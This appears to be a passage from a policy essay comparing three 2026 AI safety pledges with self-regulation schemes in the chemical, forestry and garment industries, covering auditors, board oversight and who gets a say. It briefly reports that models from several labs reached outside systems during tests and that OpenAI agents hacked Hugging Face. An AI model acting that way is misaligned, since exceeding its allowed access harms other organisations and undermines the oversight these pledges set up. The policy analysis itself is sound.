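| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Attended |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Attended |
| Google | Signed | – | Attended |
| Nvidia | Signed | – | Attended |
| Meta | Signed | – | – |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Signed | – | – |
| Microsoft | Attended only | Signed | Attended |
| Amazon | Attended only | – | Attended |

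A dash means that published lists don't include the company.

### Four layers of control

Six executives signed the Accord with President Trump: Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Hindustan Times reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. None appears to have explained why. It is more surprising that Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, because both have published their own safety frameworks.

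The Accord sets out four layers of control but no deadlines. The White House announced some deadlines on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies.

| Layer | What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as they should, during training and use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
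| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Check independently that the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the auditors' reports and make sure problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The White House Accord names the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the wording on hacking with accidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached outside systems during tests. The companies were therefore responding to recent harm, mainly to other organisations.

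According to InfoCity's *Дональд Трамп и главы IT-гигантов США подписали соглашение о контроле над ИИ* (2026), the Accord makes each company responsible for having controls that keep its technology behaving as intended. This is a sensible standard for an agent that breaks out of a test environment, but it does little for people harmed by a product that works as designed. Until August 2025, Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A chatbot that did so was behaving as Meta intended, so an auditor could have truthfully reported that the controls were working.

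The fourth layer probably changes little for OpenAI and Anthropic, since both already have a safety committee of directors. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, a power that accounts of the Accord don't mention. The layer could matter more at Google, where outside reviewers couldn't tell who can overrule the executives on a release. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a committee that defied him would depend on him not using those votes against it.

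### Who drafted the Accord

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about the Accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026), citing Semafor, which published Gold's article, reports that Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the major companies could agree on, and sent a draft to other executives before the White House meeting. Huang helped to win their support.

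If this account is right, the companies went from an idea to a signed text in about a week, which left no time for public consultation. The two main organisers had also reportedly argued against an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision when speaking to Trump. In *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Constantin (2026) had complained in early September that every binding AI review proposed in Washington had ended up voluntary, a pattern the Accord fits.

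Meta had reached an expensive settlement in August over harm to teenagers, but teenagers don't appear in the accounts of the text. The most likely explanation is that hacking was that month's crisis and the reason the executives had come to Washington.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The Accord provides for neither a common auditor appointed by the government nor a single testing method, Business Standard notes. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient with the client, much as credit-rating agencies did before the financial crisis. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report, avoids this problem by taking no payment. The six companies could weaken the incentive while still paying for audits by putting the money into a shared fund and letting the government's task force assign the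 auditors.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards to audit against. The board committees are supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, so a committee could hold its first review before the standards are finished. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

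It is unclear whether the public will see the audit results. Under the Accord, the auditors' reports go to the board committee, and no account of the Accord or the December statement mentions a duty to publish them. Some details could help attackers, but a company could safely publish the auditor's name, the subjects covered and whether it had fixed any problems found. Without that information, outsiders would have to trust the company's claim that the audit went well.

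The follow-up still makes the Accord easier to enforce. According to a White House statement quoted in CNA (2026), the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, and it will be fairly easy to check whether they did. It would be much harder to show that a company hadn't "aimed" to hold a committee meeting. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, would be well placed to notice a missed deadline because he is a vice-chair of the task force and attended the December meeting.

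### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about fifty people in Paris and online on 9 November 2026. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the signatories announced by the Canadian prime minister's office:

- six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
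- four civil-society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

BetaKit notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call. xAI and Nvidia didn't either, so only two of the Accord's six companies joined. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, as did the US Treasury secretary, but none of their countries was on the initial list of signatories. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes Macron as saying that France had secured commitments "from everyone", which seems overstated given who didn't sign. The Call remains open to new signatories.

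ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the promises in the most detail. On testing, the signatories will set up a common framework for assessing advanced models, with special attention to cyberattacks, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks, and loss of control. Developers will make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

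The repository is the clearest improvement on the Accord, because it would let a hospital or a journalist compare models. Its usefulness depends largely on who decides what is sensitive, since a broad definition could leave little in it. Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity among its reasons for redacting parts of METR's review.

The signatories will strengthen early-warning alerts and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control, and will consider a new mechanism for international cooperation. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, which shows why prompt warnings matter. But a warning system that leaves out Google, Meta and the two leading AI powers would miss a large share of what happens at the frontier.

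Developers also promise mechanisms for interrupting their systems. BetaKit describes this more strongly, as a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong, but a company can build such a mechanism without saying when it will use it. The promise is harder to keep for a developer such as Mistral, whose users can download its models.

The governments also promised to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, partly to protect the people affected. The Lebanese family's lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of Mathias Habib would test the promise about responsibility. The harm crossed a border, but one death probably doesn't count as "large-scale", even if many similar deaths together would.

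Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. The Call is now less specific than the Accord, which at least has dates.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III brought AI leaders together in September 2026 at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that arranges discussions between American and European leaders, then ran confidential talks to draft the principles. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the participants included representatives of technology companies, government and academia.

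The ten principles cover much more than the other two pledges. They call for prudence at the frontier, human control over decisions with very serious consequences, and systems that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". They also call for AI to serve the environment, create fulfilling work and widen access to education. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) adds that the benefits and burdens of AI should be shared fairly.

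The wording on burdens could cover people who live beside data centres. In Memphis, xAI's neighbours breathed exhaust from its turbines while its customers around the world used Grok. The principle doesn't define fair sharing, which might require the company to pay for air monitoring or move the turbines, or might mean only that local people get some of the jobs. A resident who thought the split unfair would have nobody to complain to.

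Another principle, quoted by The National, gives developers and deployers "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". There is a strong case that the harm from Grok's sexualised images was foreseeable, because a press report had warned seven months earlier that Grok would undress women on request. xAI developed the model and X deployed it, so under this principle they would share responsibility for the harm to the women. But neither is known to have endorsed the principles, and nobody has the job of deciding what share is proportionate.

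The Greek news site Newsit reports that the companies signed no formal document, so the text doesn't legally bind them. The organisers didn't intend it to prescribe a regulatory system, and the king hopes it will encourage people to turn principles into practice. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text but said that putting it into practice would mean being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, which the principles leave others to work out.

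### The three texts compared

| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Misuse in general |
| Weapons | Biological and chemical | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological | Misuse in general |
| Models beyond human control | Unintended hacking | Loss of control | "Potential existential risks" |
| Damage to the environment | – | – | AI should serve the environment |
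| Work and education | – | – | Both |
| Suicide and emotional dependence | – | – | – |
| Sexualised images | – | – | – |
| Groups outside companies, governments and academia | None known | Four organisations | None known, apart from the charity that ran the talks |

A dash means that published accounts of the text don't mention the harm. The Dumfries wording on foreseeable harms is broad enough to include emotional dependence or faked images, but a company can easily read it more narrowly.

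The more specific pledges cover fewer harms. The Accord covers a handful of dangers and specifies who should check the controls for them. The Dumfries principles mention nearly every kind of harm but assign almost no responsibilities. The Partnership on AI's guidance was similarly broad and just as easy to ignore.

The four organisations that signed the Paris Call all work on AI safety or international policy. LawZero is a non-profit research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, SaferAI produced the scores for the twelve safety frameworks, AI Safety Connect brings together people working on AI safety, and Ifri is a French foreign policy institute. Their expertise is well suited to the promises on testing, but none of them mainly represents teenagers, data workers or victims of faked images. Their signatures show that they endorse the text, but not whether they had any power to change it.

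Affected people would have had the most to contribute to the promise on liability. Families who have sued chatbot companies know from experience how long a case takes and how uncertain it is that the law can hold a developer responsible. Governments still have to work out what the promise means in practice, and they can still consult affected people as they do so.

Confidentiality probably helped rivals speak frankly at the Dumfries talks. It also means that outsiders can't tell whether anyone raised the interests of people living near data centres or proposed stronger wording. The Ditchley Foundation could publish a list of participants and the main points of disagreement without attributing remarks to anyone.

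### The case for a modest start

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) calls the Accord "deliberately light-touch" and summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Trump, who has resisted new safety rules, praised the companies for policing themselves. David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

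*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg defended the accord more modestly, as a beginning, and NDTV quotes him calling it something "the whole industry could come to". Amodei also called it only "a start", but he wants laws to follow, whereas Zuckerberg has opposed at least one plan for a regulator. The accord's text leaves room for Amodei's view, since it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

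This defence has some merit. The Accord commits Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI, which signed only one chapter. The Biden White House never set up a way to monitor its 2023 pledge, while the Trump administration's task force had the companies agree to dates within ten weeks. A stricter text that only Anthropic and OpenAI would sign might well have done less good.

An agreement that every company must sign can go no further than the most reluctant company will accept. If five companies were willing to publish their auditors' reports and a sixth refused, a text that all six could sign would have to leave publication out. Later versions face the same problem unless a government intervenes or the willing companies go further on their own. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to get a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027,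 but he would have to persuade the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call.

The need for consensus doesn't explain every omission. No AI company would publicly defend letting its model make sexual images of children, and xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited it, so the executives could have added those images to the Accord's list of risks without starting an argument. They might answer that such images are already illegal and don't require a frontier model, but hacking is also illegal, and they listed it after their own models had done it.

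## Self-regulation in chemicals, forestry and clothing

No frontier AI developer is known to have given an affected group the power to block a safety standard, so there is little direct evidence on whether this would make anyone safer. In older industries, American chemical companies asked their plants' neighbours for advice, a forestry body gave social and environmental groups two thirds of the votes, and clothing brands signed a contract that unions could enforce.

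### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care. The association required all its members to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but didn't specify by how much, so each company chose its own target, much as AI developers choose their own thresholds.

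The programme urged companies to set up community advisory panels near their plants. The US environmental regulator, the EPA, describes these as company-sponsored groups that discuss environmental issues and offer input. According to Dow's *Rubbertown Community Advisory Council*, community members have led a panel in Rubbertown, an industrial district of Louisville, Kentucky, since 1991, and local companies pay for it. Panel members can question a plant manager about a leak but can't order a repair, which makes this consultation on the five-step scale.

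*Community advisory panels within the chemical industry* (Lynn and Chess, 1994) counted over 200 panels and warned that they could become "vehicles of persuasion" instead of making plants safer. There are now nearly 230, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*. *Citizen Advisory Committees and Environmental Policy* (Lynn and Busenberg, 1995) reviewed 14 studies of similar committees and found that the committees' influence varied from case to case.

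The industry also had a national panel of about fifteen unpaid outsiders, including environmental campaigners, academics and a former union organiser, which met on 49 weekends over twelve years. By its own account, the panel helped to shape the codes and persuaded the industry to start outside checks. The association disbanded it in 2001 and planned a new body to advise its president directly. In a farewell message, the American Chemistry Council Public Advisory Panel (2001) complained that the association had given it selected information and made little use of its feedback on important changes. The panel had no power to stop the association from disbanding it, and OpenAI's Expert Council and Anthropic's outside reviewers also depend on the company that chose them.

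### Did the chemical companies get cleaner?

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with other chemical companies. King and Lenox had ten years of data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

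Members of the programme polluted more than comparable firms to begin with, and they improved no faster. In some models they improved more slowly, but this difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction while doing no better than companies outside the programme.

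The chemical industry's current figures also lack a comparison. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but gives no figure for non-members. AI developers' reports of fewer bad answers are similarly hard to interpret without a comparison.

King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that companies assessed their own progress and that the association says it has never expelled a member. Nash also points out that the comparison covers only toxic emissions, mostly from before outside checks began. Earlier interviews at 16 firms found that employees at virtually all of them were more involved with local communities, which emissions data don't measure.

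Later estimates, using data up to 2001, suggest that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

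The difference between pollution and accidents may arise because companies mainly fix what hurts them. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The programme also seems to have protected companies from each other's mistakes, since Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one firm did less harm to other firms after the programme began. AI companies may also focus on what hurts them, since the White House Accord covers hacking by their own models but not emotional dependence.

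From 2005 the association required members to hire outside certifiers. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. These results are discouraging for the Accord, which relies heavily on hired auditors. Nash's account of the earlier, optional checks suggests a reason. Those checks established, for example, whether a company had a plan for a chemical spill, but not whether the plan worked.

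### Forestry

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, sets standards for responsible logging and lets certified companies put its label on their wood and paper. Its members vote in three chambers: economic, environmental and social. The social chamber includes trade unions and Indigenous organisations. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between richer and poorer countries, so a large paper company can't outvote everyone else by recruiting its suppliers as members.

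According to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*, more than half the voting power in each chamber must be present for a motion to pass. The motion then needs a majority in each chamber and two thirds of the votes overall. Abstentions don't count for or against.

| Economic | Environmental | Social | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 45% | 77% | Fails: no majority in the social chamber |
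| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Fails: less than two thirds overall |
| 55% | 75% | 80% | 70% | Passes |

Each chamber therefore has a veto, but a group within a chamber can still be outvoted. In 2025 members proposed a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) would have made this proposal the only new motion members could submit during that year's assembly. The fourth chamber isn't in FSC's list of motions that passed (FSC, 2025), though members voted to make certification easier for Indigenous peoples.

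Equal votes don't guarantee the result that campaigners want, either. In 2022 FSC members agreed to allow certification of plantations that had replaced natural forest between 1994 and 2020. The campaign group Earthsight objected that companies had cleared many of these forests illegally and abused Indigenous people. The motion won large majorities in all three chambers, according to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. Supporters could argue that the companies would have to repair past damage before they got the label. Members with real power can reasonably accept a compromise that others with similar aims think is a mistake.

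Members also need time and money to take part. The 2025 assembly lasted six days in Panama. Members could vote online, but they still had to study 36 motions. Individuals who join without an organisation share only 10% of their sub-chamber's votes, so all the individual members in the southern half of the social chamber together hold less than 2% of all votes.

Certification is expensive too. The Bhutanese's *New forest certification to boost Bhutan’s timber value* (2026) reports that a pilot covering about 50,000 hectares in Bhutan has $4.7 million from a World Bank-funded project, or $94 a hectare. That money covers other work as well as certification, but a village with a small forest would struggle to pay even a fraction of that without help.

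The evidence on how certification affects forests is mixed. Researchers who compared certified forests with similar uncertified ones found less deforestation in the certified forests in Indonesia but no clear effect in Mexico. FSC (2026) reports that at Taan Forest, a Canadian company owned by the Haida Nation, the number of protected cultural features, such as very large cedars, has risen from 538 to more than 600,000 since certification in 2011.

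Much of that increase presumably comes from searching more thoroughly, because the area of the reserves for these features grew only from 494 to 1,687 hectares, though that still more than tripled it. But the Haida own the company, and new land-use rules came into force a year before certification, so FSC's voting system may have contributed little. The case is better evidence for ownership by the affected community, which gives it much more control than a seat on a standards body.

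### Clothing

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working for Western brands had visited factories in the building before the collapse. Within weeks, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 200 companies eventually joined.

The Bangladesh Accord differed from an ordinary pledge in several ways:

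- Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.
- The brands paid for inspections, but an independent chief inspector ran them and published the results.
- Brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, and stop buying from any that refused to make them.
- Workers could complain confidentially and refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought was unsafe.
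- Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award.

Engineers inspected more than 1,000 factories in the first year and a half and found over 80,000 hazards, including locked exits, bad wiring and overloaded floors. By May 2018, when the first agreement expired, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the initial inspections. Most repairs were late, though, and few factories had finished everything on their original lists. The Accord cut off more than a hundred suppliers for failing to make progress.

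Unions used the arbitration clause twice. In 2016 they brought cases in The Hague against two brands, alleging that the brands had not made suppliers complete repairs on time or helped to pay for them. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories. This is unusually clear evidence that giving an affected group legal power changed what companies did. The brands were never publicly named because the proceedings were confidential.

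It is harder to tell how much of the overall improvement was due to the unions. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, with no union signatories. It reported that its factories had finished about 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. The Alliance might have done less without competition from the Accord, and both schemes reported their own figures. Still, money, engineers and the threat of losing customers may have mattered more than the unions' votes.

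The Accord was also narrow, so its strong enforcement did little about dangers it left out. It didn't cover wages, or factories that supplied only companies that hadn't signed it. It also didn't cover boilers at first, and in 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory inspected under the Accord.

In 2020, after pressure from factory owners and the government, the Accord handed its work in Bangladesh to a new council on which factory owners also had seats. The unions' legal rights came from a contract with the brands, so the unions had to negotiate a new contract to keep those rights.

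### The review of forty schemes

MSI Integrity, an American non-profit, spent a decade studying multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and other groups jointly set standards. Its 2020 review of 40 initiatives found that only about 13% had affected people on their governing bodies. *The New Regulators* (2018), an earlier Kenan Institute for Ethics report on the same research, found that only 49% involved affected communities in any of their activities. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* quotes the 2020 review's conclusion that "this grand experiment has failed" as a way to protect human rights, though the schemes could still be useful for learning and building trust.

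The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* argues against dismissing the schemes. The review shows that companies shouldn't treat a multi-stakeholder label as proof that people are safe. But about five of the 40 schemes (13%) gave affected people seats, which is far too few to show whether such seats help.

Even seats might not have been enough. MSI Integrity's *Rethinking MSIs* points out that members' influence also depends on whether they have the time and money to take part, and that a company can leave a voluntary scheme. A trade union on the board of the planned Standards Authority for AI could face both problems.

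### What AI companies could copy

The Bangladesh Accord's model would suit data labelling particularly well, because AI developers often buy this work from contractors, as clothing brands buy shirts from factories. Developers and data workers' unions could sign a contract that limited exposure to violent material, funded independent inspections and gave workers access to arbitration. Developers would also have to pay contractors enough to comply. DeepMind has voluntary rules on pay and communication for this work, but workers would need something like the Accord to enforce them.

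Customers could enforce standards for the models themselves. Nash reports that the chemical distributors' association was much stricter than the manufacturers' association and expelled nine companies for refusing an on-site check. Its members depended on manufacturers who wanted proof of safe handling. Hospitals and school districts could similarly refuse to buy a chatbot until its developer had passed tests chosen with patients or pupils. This would give the developer a commercial reason to comply, but it wouldn't protect people who use the free version at home.

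AI also needs something like the emissions reports that King and Lenox used. King and Lenox warn that their study would have been almost impossible in many other industries. If every developer had to report serious incidents in the same format, along with how many people used each product, researchers could check whether companies that signed a pledge improved faster than those that didn't. Reporting would have to be compulsory, because otherwise companies that disclosed all their incidents would look more dangerous than those that hid some.

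Andrew King has since argued that effective programmes combine outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. King and Lenox cite the American nuclear industry as a possible success. Its self-regulatory body had few members and the backing of a government regulator that could shut down a reactor, much as FINRA has the backing of the SEC.

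### Where the comparison breaks down

The people affected by a chemical plant or a clothing factory are fairly easy to identify, because they live near it or work there. Industry polls in the United States found that people living within a few miles of a plant could tell one chemical company from another, while the wider public couldn't. A plant's neighbours can also meet and compare symptoms. ChatGPT's users are scattered around the world, and someone who becomes dependent on it may not know anyone else with the same problem.

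| Affected group | Closest older case | Who could represent them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers | Garment workers | Unions and workers' associations | Contractors can move the work to another country |
| Residents near data centres | Neighbours of chemical plants | Residents' groups | Officials may want the investment |
| Teenagers who use chatbots | No close match | Youth and parents' organisations | Teenagers and parents often disagree |
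| People in faked sexual images | No close match | Victim support organisations | Most don't know they are at risk until it happens |
| Victims of a future catastrophe | No close match | Elected governments | Nobody knows who they will be |

Imperfect representation can still be useful. Most Bangladeshi garment workers didn't belong to a union in 2013, but the unions' contract protected them anyway. Similarly, a victim support organisation could insist that an image editor block requests to undress people, even if it can't predict whose photographs will be misused. It would need enough experience of past cases to recognise the danger and enough independence to object.

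The hazards also differ. An engineer inspecting a factory can see a locked fire exit, and removing the lock largely solves the problem. An AI model may behave well in a test and badly in a long conversation, and its developer may replace it a few months later, so inspectors would have to inspect repeatedly.

Future victims are the hardest group to give a say. Nurses and emergency planners could help judge how well a hospital would cope with an engineered virus, but they couldn't consent to the risk for everyone who might catch it. An elected government has a better claim to decide, though only for its own citizens.
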